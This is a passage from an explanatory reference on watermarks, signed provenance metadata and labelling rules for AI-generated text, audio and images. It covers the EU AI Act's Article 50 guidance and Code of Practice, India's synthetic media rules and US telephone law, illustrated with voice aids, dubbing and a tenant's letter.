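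OpenAI's position has since changed, mainly because of the EU's AI Act. On 5 October 2026, it announced watermarks for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Business customers elsewhere can turn them on for text generated through OpenAI's API, but watermarks are not a global default. OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives.

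Restricting access to the detector gives non-native writers some protection, since a landlord or employer cannot act on a mark they cannot read. OpenAI currently accepts applications only to study text provenance. Anthropic's list of eligible users is broader and includes educational organisations, so the risk of stigma there depends more on how teachers interpret a positive result.

Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes Claude users who worry that readers will take a watermark as proof that AI did all the work. One insisted on having supplied the instructions, context and decisions, while another commenter replied that only people who want to lie would object to watermarks. That reply has some force against a student passing off a generated essay, but not against the Polish-speaking tenant, who has nothing to hide from the landlord but could still lose credibility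 if the landlord treats the letter as machine-made.

### Watermarks in sound and images

An image or audio watermark slightly changes the pixels or the sound. Some image methods build the watermark into the random noise the generator starts from (Ide, Park and colleagues, *Signals of Provenance*, 2025). OpenAI adds SynthID watermarks to its generated images and audio, and anyone can upload a file to its public checker. Audio clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally work best. Cropping, compression or added noise can make the watermarks undetectable.

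A text watermark gets weaker as the person chooses more of the words. An audio watermark is equally strong no matter who chose the words, because it is embedded in the sound. If Nick Varley's speech synthesiser adds one, it is present throughout his speech, even though he wrote every sentence and a text detector would find no watermark in the transcript.

Harrell's implant would give a similar result. Its language model picks the sentence that best fits his brain signals, so a watermarking key could have almost no effect on the words, but a synthesiser that adds a watermark would mark all the sound. Even when a communication aid expands "coffee, milk, hot" into a full sentence, the text is too short for a watermark to be detected. In the worked example, ten words all chosen by a model would score only about 1.1.

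An audio mark can therefore reveal that someone uses a voice aid. For example, a job applicant with motor neurone disease might speak through a cloned voice in a telephone interview and prefer not to discuss the illness yet. If the employer ran the recording through a checker, a positive result would not identify the applicant or the diagnosis, since OpenAI's signals contain no information about the user. The interviewer would have to guess why the voice was synthetic, and might unfairly suspect fraud or correctly infer medical information that the applicant had chosen to keep private. As synthetic voices improve, the watermark is more likely to be the only clue that a voice is synthetic.

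The same check would do little to catch an impostor, who can use open-source cloning software that adds no mark. Telephone compression might also erase the applicant's mark, so people who rely on voice aids can't predict when a check will expose them.

### What a signed record contains

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), which accompanies version 2.4 of the standard, explains how software builds a record. The software first writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when someone made it and with which tool. One assertion ties the record to the content through a hash, a short code calculated from the file. The software then gathers the assertions into a claim, and the signer, such as the company behind the tool, signs the claim with a private key. If anyone later alters the content or the record, the hashes or the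 signature no longer match.

Each record begins with the action "created" for a new file or "opened" for a change to an existing one. An action can include a source type, the main field other software reads to check whether AI was involved.

| Source type | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Content that a model made entirely, without existing media as a main input | A street that does not exist |
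| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Content that someone augmented, corrected or enhanced with generative AI | A family photograph with a sharpened face |
| compositeSynthetic | A mixture with at least one AI-generated element | A real product against a generated background |
| humanEdits | Changes that a person made | A generated picture that an artist partly repainted |

These categories separate full generation from enhancement, which a watermark cannot do. They are still coarse, because removing a speck of dust and adding a crowd to an empty square can both count as AI enhancement.

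Software can blur these categories further when it applies them. In C2PA's own example of enhancing an existing file with AI, the enhancement step carries trainedAlgorithmicMedia, the same value as an image generated entirely by AI. The record is accurate, since it also shows that the software opened an earlier file, but a platform that searches only for that value would treat a retouched photograph as a generated one. C2PA's "regions of interest" partly address this by identifying the part of an image or the stretch of audio that AI changed.

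Platforms act on such signals. Ide and colleagues describe the rules that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had in 2025. Meta automatically put an "AI info" label on images when it detected embedded signals or when the creator had used Meta's AI tools. Creators had to label realistic synthetic video and audio themselves, and Meta acknowledged that it couldn't detect AI-made video or audio that lacked the signals. TikTok also labelled content based on Content Credentials, and its labels were permanent. Under rules like these, a photographer whose editing software keeps accurate records is more likely to get a label than someone whose tool keeps none.

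In 2024 OpenAI described signed metadata as free of false positives, because the signature is hard to forge. That is true if the question is only whether a company's tool handled the file, but a photograph with a valid record can still be genuine. It is also easy to mistake a fake photograph for a genuine one, since a screenshot or file conversion can remove the record without a trace.

### The three cases under both kinds of mark

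| | Watermark | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Varley's speech | None in his words; throughout the sound if his synthesiser adds one | An audio file saved from the synthesiser would probably count as fully generated |
| Dubbed speech | Throughout the new soundtrack if the dubbing tool adds one; possibly in translated subtitles | Can link the dubbed video to the original and identify the soundtrack as AI-made |
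| Tenant's letter | Depends on its length and on how many words the model chose | None if the tenant pastes the text into an email; present in a PDF exported from ChatGPT |

In Varley's case, the provenance record depends on which device makes the file. If his software saves and signs the recording, the source type is the same as for an invented statement in a stolen voice. If a camera that supports C2PA films him giving the speech in the council chamber, the record describes an ordinary camera recording, although it contains the same synthetic voice. A speech tool could add his typed text to the record as an input, since the standard allows for prompts, but then anyone who received the file might be able to read his draft.

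Signed metadata and a watermark can give opposite results for the same letter. If a tenant writes every word and asks ChatGPT only to turn the text into a PDF, the file carries a signed record of AI processing but probably no detectable watermark. If a tenant copies a fully generated letter into an email, the metadata is lost, but the watermark may survive because it is in the words themselves. Neither mark shows whether the tenant's claim about a leaking roof is true.

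Signed metadata helps most with dubbing. A complete record can lead a journalist from the Korean version of a talk back to the Portuguese original, so a translator can check the dub against what the speaker said. A watermark contains no such link. If a platform strips the metadata on upload, only the watermark in the soundtrack is left, and an accurate dub carries the same watermark as a speech fabricated with the same tool.

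## How EU law treats benign synthetic content

AI companies now mark so much of their output largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Two of its paragraphs matter most for benign content. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks, and Article 50(4) requires professional users to label deep fakes and some published text. The mark can be invisible, but people must be able to see or hear the label without any tool.

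The most detailed official reading of both duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, but regulators will probably start from them. On its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the Commission explains that the aim is to let people know when content is AI-generated so they can decide how far to rely on it. Both duties therefore depend first on how the content was made, and the exceptions largely determine how the law treats a voice aid, a dubbed speech or a drafted letter.

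### Providers, deployers and private individuals

Providers put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use a system under their own authority, which the Commission takes to mean deciding whether and how to use it. A company that sells voice cloning is a provider, and a broadcaster that uses the clone in a programme is a deployer. When employees use a system on their employer's instructions, the employer is the deployer. A platform that only hosts other people's content is neither, though the Commission encourages it to keep the content's marks and labels in place. A platform that dubs videos with its own software is a provider. It is probably also a deployer if it decides which videos to dub.

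People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer duties. The Commission's examples include a student who writes homework with AI and someone who posts a deep fake on social media in a personal capacity. An activity counts as professional if it brings in regular income or has any business, occupational or freelance purpose. Providers must mark AI output whether the use is personal or professional, so the company behind an image generator must mark deep fakes made for a personal Christmas card, even though the person who makes the card need not label them.

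The social-media example departs from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), which went out for consultation in May. Under the draft, individuals who publicly spread deep fakes on matters of public interest might have had to disclose them, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026). The final text requires no label under the Act for a private person's misleading video of a politician, although other laws may forbid the video. It does require one for a company's synthetic video of its own chief executive.

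The tenant with the leaking roof is acting privately and has no duty to disclose anything. People who speak through a voice clone may gain and lose the exemption several times a day, because talking to family is personal, while talking to a client or a council meeting is probably professional.

### What must carry a mark

The marking duty does not cover all AI output. The Commission places short outputs outside it, such as single words, image captions and alt text (the written description of an image that a screen reader reads aloud to a blind person). Source code and messages that only machines read are also outside it. The duty exists to help people tell AI-made content from other content, and this material has little bearing on that. A description of a complicated chart that runs to several paragraphs is a harder case, because it serves the same readers as alt text but is not short.

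Two exceptions cover text, sound and images that would otherwise need a mark. The first is for systems that assist with standard editing, meaning they prepare existing content for publication without generating anything new. Small improvements to grammar, readability, quality or format qualify. The second is for systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Neither exception applies when a change affects the meaning, style or intent of the content. The Commission gives one set of examples for both exceptions.

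| | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spelling and grammar correction, minor polishing, translation | Summaries; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Speech and sound | Noise removal, transcripts of conversations, assistive speech for disabled people | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |
| Images and video | Removing dust spots or red-eye, blurring faces, colouring a black-and-white picture | Replacing a face; adding or removing people in a way that changes the meaning; realistic video of events that never happened |

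These examples sort the tenant's letters by whether the model changed their meaning, while a watermark score depends on how many words the model chose. Correcting "definately" needs no mark. Turning "You need to fix this roof now" into a polite request probably does, because it changes the intent. Expanding three notes into a letter that mentions damaged belongings probably does too. A translation needs no mark, although a model chose every word. The letter the tenant drafted in Polish therefore has the same legal status as one with corrected spelling, which seems right because every point in both letters came from the tenant.

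The Commission added translation to the list of exclusions late. According to an analysis published by Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the marking duty in the May draft covered even single-purpose translation engines. In the final version, the Commission explicitly excluded translations, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

The tenant may gain little from the exemption, because a company may mark exempt text anyway, as Anthropic does. To apply the exemption, a general chatbot would have to determine for each request whether it was translating, polishing or composing. Marking everything is simpler and creates no legal risk under Article 50, so the tenant's translated letter will often have a watermark that the law does not require.

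Assistive speech raises a similar problem. The exception covers AI-generated content that "only transforms authentic human input through assistive technologies", and the Commission names AAC and customised neural voices as examples. But it also lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice as something providers must mark, and Nick Varley's voice clone fits both descriptions. The two can be reconciled if the need for a mark depends on the purpose and the input. The same sentence, produced by the same model in the same voice, might then need no mark if a disabled person typed it to communicate, but need one if a podcaster typed it to save studio time.

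A firm that makes only speech aids can easily apply the exemption from marking. A general voice-cloning company cannot tell from the audio which customers use it as a speech aid, so it would have to ask about their health before leaving the mark off. The Commission also tells providers not to process information, for marking purposes, about who created the content. Many people who use a general service as a speech aid will therefore probably get marked audio despite the exemption.

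### The deep-fake test

Only AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video can be deep fakes. The Commission splits the definition in Article 3(60) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The content appreciably resembles its subject. The similarity must be high but need not be exact.
2. The subject exists. The Commission reads this broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a realistic portrait of an invented person qualifies and a dragon does not.
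3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity or event. A person's voice counts.
4. The content would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful.

Most disputes will concern the fourth condition, which content meets if it falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or the way it came about, including whether real people took part. It is truthful if what it represents is correct. The test does not require intent to deceive. It depends on the message, the setting and what the foreseeable audience expects, rather than on an imaginary average viewer. Content may meet the condition if children or elderly people will foreseeably see it and would take it for real.

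Like the EU test, the definition of deception at the start of this reference does not depend on intention, but it does require the audience to rely on a false belief. The EU test requires only that the content could mislead someone about its origin or its facts, even if they would not act on the mistake. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. The executive presumably agreed to the video, meant the message and would answer for it, and employees are unlikely to lose anything by believing it was filmed. The video would pass the working test of legitimacy, but EU law still requires a label.

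Elsewhere the Commission focuses more on what a viewer might wrongly conclude. An advertisement showing a real car against a generated landscape is not a deep fake if it does not mislead anyone about the car, but a generated picture that makes the product look better than it is counts as one. Movie actors performing in front of a generated prairie need no disclosure, but a generated or digitally de-aged actor does. The Commission also excludes a cloned voice that plays fictional characters in an audiobook, provided nobody is deceived about who the narrators are.

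Deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar works are subject to a lighter disclosure rule. The deployer must still disclose the deep fake but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. The audience must be able to recognise the genre from the style, the setting or their expectations, and a work that is both informative and creative is treated as informative. A satirical image of a politician in an absurd scene qualifies, but a teleshopping video with synthetic customers does not. Reed Smith concludes that advertisers will have very little room to use the lighter rule.

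Either kind of label addresses only disclosure. The Commission stresses that deployers must still respect data protection, intellectual property and people's rights over their image and voice, so a labelled clone of someone who did not consent can still be unlawful.

### Published text and human review

Text needs a label only when a deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission treats text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, which excludes private correspondence and internal company documents. "Public interest" covers politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. It includes an AI-generated summary of a newspaper's article about a town council decision and a company report for investors, but not AI-generated fantasy novels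 or ordinary product descriptions.

Even text on these subjects needs no label if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Review means that someone with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined the substance and, at a minimum, checked the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. The Commission also expects publishers to make contact details for the responsible person or organisation easy to find.

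The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. Suppose an editor approves an article about a hospital closure, and an AI system then shortens it into a phone alert. The alert needs its own review or a label, even though a human approved the article. A late spelling correction presumably does not count as substantive. The rule is sensible because a model can easily drop the "may" from "the hospital may close" after the last person has read the text.

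The Commission's examples of text that qualifies for the labelling exception include a human-reviewed, AI-supported translation of a human-written article. This implies that an unreviewed translation needs a label, even though text translation is exempt from marking. A local newspaper that uses a model to publish its council reports in Polish would therefore need either someone who reads Polish well enough to check them or a notice on every report.

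The human-review exception comes closest to the idea that someone should be accountable for a text, whoever or whatever wrote it. A tenants' association can publish a model-drafted article about the council's neglected flats without a label if a knowledgeable volunteer has checked the facts and the association takes responsibility for the article. The exception is hard to enforce because readers can see the editor's contact details but can't tell whether the editor read the text.

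### The Code of Practice

The guidelines explain what the duties cover, and a voluntary code sets out how to fulfil them. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) has one section for providers and one for deployers. According to the European Commission's web page for the code, the Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part in the process.

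Providers who sign must normally use at least two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is currently effective, reliable, robust and interoperable enough. This rule covers audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs. Loose text, such as a chat reply, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) does not need one. Signatories may also record more about how AI changed a file. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, interprets this option as a reference to C2PA and related metadata.

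Signatories must also let people check for the marks, generally free of charge. If the general public may encounter the content, they must have access to the checker. Because checks on loose text can give misleading results, providers may restrict them to verified users such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. Detectors that work without a mark are optional because the experts did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

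An employer who wants to check the recorded voice of the job applicant with motor neurone disease now has to guess which company's checker to try. By 2 February 2027 signatories must make their watermark checks work together, for example through a shared service or a signal in the file showing which checker to use. That will help people catch fraud and make any mark on the applicant's voice easier to find.

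Deployers who sign must use an icon built around the letters "AI", or an equivalent label. The AI Office designed a plain version, one marked "generated" and one marked "modified". In user tests across several member states, the versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The icon must be visible without a click, and on a video it must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. Flattery objected to the Beckham malaria appeal partly because viewers miss notices in the closing credits. Showing the icon at the start addresses that objection for ordinary deep fakes. For artistic works, Bontcheva and colleagues list end credits as one possible place for the notice but also require disclosure by the time of first exposure, and these two provisions are hard to reconcile.

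Audio without a screen needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, in the language of the content or in English. For long or live audio, signatories add reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements.

Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures for published text. Other signatories must have a written policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and which staff are assigned to review. They need not document the review of each text. This is modest paperwork for a company, but more of a burden for a group like a tenants' association.

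The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did the same the next day. Signatories can therefore use the code to demonstrate compliance, though signing is not conclusive proof, and regulators will focus on whether they follow it. Companies that do not sign must show that their own measures work, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

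By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia and Resemble.ai have signed as providers. ElevenLabs, which cloned Jennifer Wexton's voice, and xAI are not on the list. Both companies still have to comply with the Act, but an AAC user whose voice comes from a company that hasn't signed has less public information about how it handles marks.

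### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 for new and existing systems, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The amendment did not delay the duty to label deep fakes and public-interest text. Nobody has to go back and label deep fakes made before 2 August. For text, the publication date counts, so an AI-generated article written in July and published in September needs a label unless a human has reviewed it.

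Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Fines must be proportionate, and regulators consider how serious the breach was and whether it was negligent or intentional. Intent therefore affects the size of the fine, but not whether something is a deep fake.

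National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions. Authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. A political opponent could therefore complain about a councillor's unlabelled voice clone without having been misled by it. Garina expects much to depend on how authorities interpret the case-by-case tests, especially the line between a deep fake and ordinary editing.

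### Does a voice aid need a deep-fake label?

The Commission exempts assistive speech from marking but not from labelling, so whether a cloned voice needs a label at work depends on whether it counts as a deep fake. Varley's council is in England, but the question would apply directly to a councillor in Cork with the same illness and equipment. It might also apply to Varley, because the Commission counts posting a deep fake on the open internet as distributing it in the EU.

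The Cork councillor's synthetic speech resembles the voice of a real person, and the councillor is probably using it professionally. The words are the councillor's own, so the speech is truthful. It is less clear whether the speech is authentic, because the Commission's definition of authenticity includes how the content came about, and a listener who believes the councillor is speaking aloud is wrong about that.

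The answer may depend on the setting. People in the council chamber can see the device and probably know about the illness, so they are not misled. A clip on local radio is different because listeners can't see the device. The clip would also sound much like one of the Commission's examples of a deep fake, a podcast in which cloned voices of the regular presenters discuss the news.

The audiobook example, however, weighs against a label because it makes deception about identity the important question, and nobody who hears the councillor's clone is wrong about whose words they are. The purpose of the duty also weighs against a label, since it exists to reduce impersonation, fraud and manipulation, and the councillor is not impersonating anyone. The Commission mentions "improving accessibility" among the minor changes that do not create a deep fake, but that passage concerns edits to existing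 content, and synthetic speech made from typed text is new content.

The better reading is that a voice aid needs no label when the person whose voice it reproduces chose the words and the audience knows who is speaking. But this is not explicit in the text, and a cautious broadcaster or employer could reasonably decide otherwise. Under the code, the councillor's radio interview would then open with an announcement that the voice is artificial, and a long interview might include reminders. If the aid's user is an employee, the employer may be the deployer, so a school could end up deciding whether its teacher's voice needs a notice.

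The human-review exception makes the result seem stranger. The same councillor could have a model draft a newsletter article about road repairs, check it, take responsibility for it and publish it without a label. A speech on the same subject might need a label even though the councillor typed every word, because a machine produced the sound. Treating sound more strictly has some justification, because people use recordings, but not newsletters, as evidence that a person said something. The councillor did say these words, however, in the only way now available, so the recording is good evidence of that.

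The Commission could settle the matter by adding assistive speech to its examples of content that is not a deep fake. It has promised to review the guidelines based on practical experience.

### Why dubbing and translated text are treated differently

The Commission's examples do not include dubbing. But if a talk is dubbed into Korean with a clone of the speaker's voice, the provider must mark the audio because it is realistic speech in a specific person's voice. A professional who publishes the dubbed talk may also have to label it as a deep fake, since viewers could believe that the speaker knows Korean. Korean subtitles for the talk need no mark, even if the same model translated the transcript.

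The Commission does not explain the difference, though it lists the type of media among the factors that make an alteration substantial. The most likely reason is that listeners tend to assume a speaker knows the language they hear, which few readers of a translated article assume about its author. New Yorkers who received Eric Adams's calls told him they had not known he spoke Mandarin. Under the guidelines those calls would probably be deep fakes, and a spoken notice at the start would have corrected the mistake.

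The risk of mistranslation is no reason to treat the subtitles and the soundtrack differently. A dropped "not" in the transcript damages both equally, and a speaker who does not know Korean can check neither. The exemption for text translation assumes that translation leaves the meaning unchanged, which is true only when the translation is accurate.

A dubbing company can avoid some of this by using a voice that does not resemble the speaker's. Viewers are used to hearing a stranger's voice over a foreign film or interview, so a label is less likely to be needed. It is unclear whether the soundtrack would still need a mark, because the Commission's example mentions only a specific person's voice, while Article 50(2) covers synthetic audio in general. A label is more likely to be needed if the speaker's lip movements are changed to fit the new words, since the dubbing is then harder to notice.

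The labeling rules also depend on genre. A studio that dubs a feature film with clones of the actors' voices can probably use the lighter regime for fiction and put the notice where it does not interrupt the story. A dubbed documentary is informative, so it would need an ordinary label if it counts as a deep fake at all.

Live call translation could avoid the marking duty by another route. The Commission allows providers to leave real-time content unmarked if it is consumed immediately and not recorded, marking is not technically feasible, and the audience knows that the content is AI-generated. Its examples are video games and virtual reality, but a translated phone call fits the description fairly well. The caller's phone would have to announce the translation so that the other person knows the speech is AI-generated.

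### When a model expands an AAC user's words

The marking exemption covers AAC technology that "only" transforms what the person put in. Software that reads typed text aloud clearly qualifies. Casey Harrell's implant probably does too, because its language model is meant to recover the sentence he tried to say, even though it sometimes fails.

Expansion is harder to classify. Suppose a user selects "coffee, milk, hot" and the device says "Could I have a hot coffee with milk, please?" The model has added grammar and politeness without changing the request. If the device says "I'd love a hot coffee with milk, I've been cold all day", it has added a fact the user never supplied. The exemption should cover the polite order but not the remark about being cold. Software could not reliably tell the two apart, because only the user knows whether they have been cold. Both sentences are far too short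 for a text watermark under the code. The code has no minimum length for audio, however, so a signatory would have to watermark the spoken version of any sentence outside the exemption.

Article 50(1) contains a more useful rule, which requires providers to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot. Where a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the Commission requires disclosure of the AI replies unless humans, as the main participants in the conversation, have properly reviewed and sent them. This can be applied to a speech device, although the Commission did not write it with AAC in mind. A user who reads three suggestions and picks one has reviewed and sent the reply. A device that listens to the other person and answers by itself, like the one Griffiths and colleagues simulated with ChatGPT, is an AI system talking directly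 to the listener, and it should disclose that.

This is close to Griffiths and colleagues' emphasis on conscious choice, and it puts the duty on the company that designs the device instead of the person who depends on it. It is unclear how much review is enough. A user who accepts a slightly wrong phrase to get a joke in on time has reviewed it for half a second. The Commission's standard for customer-service staff, who can usually take longer over a reply, gives little guidance on whether that counts.

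## Exemptions in India, the United States and China, and in publishers' rules

The European Commission had communication aids in mind when it wrote its exceptions. Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly focused on other problems, such as viral deepfakes in India or robocalls in the United States, so how their rules apply to someone who speaks through a voice clone often has to be inferred.

### India's definition and its exclusions

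India's rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology announced them. They amend the rules for intermediaries, the Indian legal term for platforms and other services that carry users' content. The duties fall on these companies, not on the person who posts. A company that neglects them can lose its safe harbour, its immunity from liability for what users publish.

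The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". According to SCC Online (2026), an Indian legal publisher, this means audio or visual material created or altered by computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true". It must also depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on an Indian government portal, gives voice cloning that meets this threshold as an example. Like the EU's deep-fake test, the definition depends on how the content appears, and it applies even if nobody acts on a false belief.

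Text is outside the definition. The ministry confirmed this in an FAQ, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026). *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a briefing by the law firm JSA, cautions that AI-written text may still be covered if it results in a false document. The tenant's letter therefore needs no label in India, even if a model drafted all of it, because it comes from the tenant. A letter forged to look as if it came from the landlord's bank would be unlawful.

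The rules also exclude three kinds of activity, each with a condition attached.

| Excluded activity | Condition | The ministry's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Routine or good-faith editing, such as formatting, colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression | It does not materially alter, distort or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning | Brightening a photograph; transcribing an interview |
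| Routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching materials and research outputs, including hypothetical or draft content | It does not produce a false document or false electronic record | Fake certificates and forged identity papers fail the condition |
| Use of computers solely to improve accessibility, clarity, quality, translation, description or searchability | It does not generate, alter or manipulate any material part of the underlying audio or video | Subtitles, captions, and audio description for visually impaired people |

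The accessibility exclusion fits voice aids badly. Its condition describes software that makes an existing recording easier to follow, but a voice aid's software generates all of the audio. The ministry's examples are also all aids for an audience rather than a speaker. Vikaspedia lists assistive technologies for disabled people among the benefits of synthetically generated information, which suggests that the government considers them to fall within the definition.

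Suppose a councillor in Pune has Nick Varley's illness and equipment, and posts a clip of a speech on Instagram. The clip is not in any of India's prohibited categories, which include sexual abuse material, false records, material on obtaining explosives or arms, and content that misrepresents a person's identity, voice or statements in a way likely to deceive. But lawful synthetic content must still carry a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken disclosure at the start. Where technically feasible, it must also carry permanent metadata with an identifier for the system that made it, and the platform must not let users remove the label or the metadata. The labelling rule therefore depends on the content's origin, while deception is one of the grounds for a ban.

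The scope of the labelling duty is unclear. Nishith Desai Associates points out that the final wording covers services that only let people share synthetic content, which could include messaging apps and cloud storage. On that reading, a voice note from the councillor to a sister would have to open with an announcement that the voice is synthetic. The company that runs the speech software might also count as an intermediary offering a tool that creates such content, in which case even live speech could need an announcement. The ministry probably intended neither result, and it could rule out both by adding an answer to its list.

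Dubbing raises a different ambiguity. The Mainstream's *India clarifies exemptions for good-faith AI use under new synthetic content rules* (2026) reports that the ministry exempts translating speeches without altering content. If "content" means the message, an accurate Hindi dub of a Tamil speech is exempt. If it means the recording, the dub is not exempt, because the software has replaced the soundtrack, and only subtitles qualify. The rule's wording supports the stricter reading, since a soundtrack is surely a material part of a video, so a cautious platform would label the dub.

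### From the draft to the final rules

The draft of October 2025, which JSA compares with the final text, was much harsher on ordinary uses. It covered all synthetic content, including text, and had no exclusions for good-faith use. It also required a label to take up at least 10% of the visual display or of the audio's duration, so a ten-minute speech through a voice aid would have needed a minute of disclosure. The final rules cover only audio and visual material, add the exclusions and require only that the label be prominent.

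Companies and civil society groups had both objected to the draft. One of the groups was WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence. In *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), WITNESS welcomes these changes as genuine improvements but objects to provisions that the ministry added without consultation, including one that lets platforms tell a private complainant the identity of a user who breaks the rules.

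In April 2026 the ministry moved back towards heavier labels. Aryan (2026), in *AI-Generated Content*, reports a proposal that the label stay visible for the whole duration of a photograph, audio, text or video. Chambers, a legal directory, quotes narrower wording that refers to the duration of the content "in visual display". The difference matters for voice aids because a continuous audible notice would make the speech hard to follow, while a caption that stays on the screen is an irritation.

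### An exemption that software has to apply

The exclusions protect honest users only if platforms apply them correctly. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask each uploader whether the content is synthetic. Before publication, they must verify the answer with automated tools or other suitable means, and then label any content they confirm is synthetic. WITNESS (2025) had asked the ministry to withdraw the verification duty because AI detection "is not an exact science", but the ministry kept it.

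WITNESS argues that detection tools give inconsistent results across file types and settings, citing its own benchmark and its work verifying suspected deepfakes. It also criticizes the rules for not requiring platforms to notify users whose content they flag, correct mistakes or hear appeals. Someone whose genuine footage of police violence is flagged as synthetic may never learn why it was removed.

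Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos (2026), all on the staff of WITNESS, note in *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* that a platform risks its legal protection if it leaves prohibited synthetic content up, but faces no consequence for removing genuine content. They therefore expect systematic over-removal. The rules reduce this pressure a little, because a platform fails in its duty only if it knowingly permits prohibited synthetic content or fails to act on it, and its verification measures need only be reasonable and proportionate. But Nishith Desai Associates finds the threshold for knowledge unclear, and expects some platforms to over-label as a precaution. For most benign content, over-labelling seems more likely than over-removal, because a label hurts a platform much less than a removal does.

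Even an accurate detector would not settle whether an exclusion applies, because it estimates whether AI was involved, while the exclusions depend on whether the change was material and made in good faith. Alimardani and colleagues describe a blurry video of a protester facing security forces in Tehran in December 2025. Someone sharpened an image from it with AI editing tools, and the Iranian government cited the visible traces of AI to dismiss the scene as fabricated, although independent fact-checkers had verified it from several angles. Under India's rules, sharpening that image should count as good-faith enhancement, but a detector would probably still flag it.

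A record of the editing would help more in such a case than a detector's result. But WITNESS notes that the identifier India requires points to the system that handled the content and does not record how AI changed it. If a human rights group used AI to subtitle its footage and a platform wrongly classified the video as synthetic, the video would get permanent metadata that looks the same as that of a fabrication made with the same service. WITNESS prefers what it calls a "recipe", which would list what AI and people each contributed, and regards C2PA's Content Credentials as the closest existing standard.

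The same amendments now also require large platforms to automatically block content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed on official orders. Meta's record gives some idea of how platforms behave under such duties. *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies. An official of the Indian Youth Congress, the opposition party's youth wing, disputes this in a petition filed in the Delhi High Court on 25 November. The petition lists birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that Meta blocked, all with the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi.

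The court has not ruled, and a large number of restrictions does not show how many were wrong. These blocks also had nothing to do with whether AI made the posts. The episode is still a warning, because finding an exact copy is technically much easier than deciding whether a video is synthetic and whether an exclusion covers it.

### Why a cloned voice is "artificial" on the telephone

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress was worried about automated sales calls and did not define either term. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, has since ruled that the phrase covers current AI technologies that resemble human voices, including voice cloning. The restriction depends on the voice the called person hears, regardless of who chose the words.

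The prohibition still applies when a person is running the call. In an earlier ruling on soundboards, which let an agent play recorded clips during a call, the FCC held that a live agent choosing the clips "does not negate" the prohibition. The same reasoning applies to a caller who types each sentence into a speech device, because the voice is still artificial even though the person is listening and deciding what to say.

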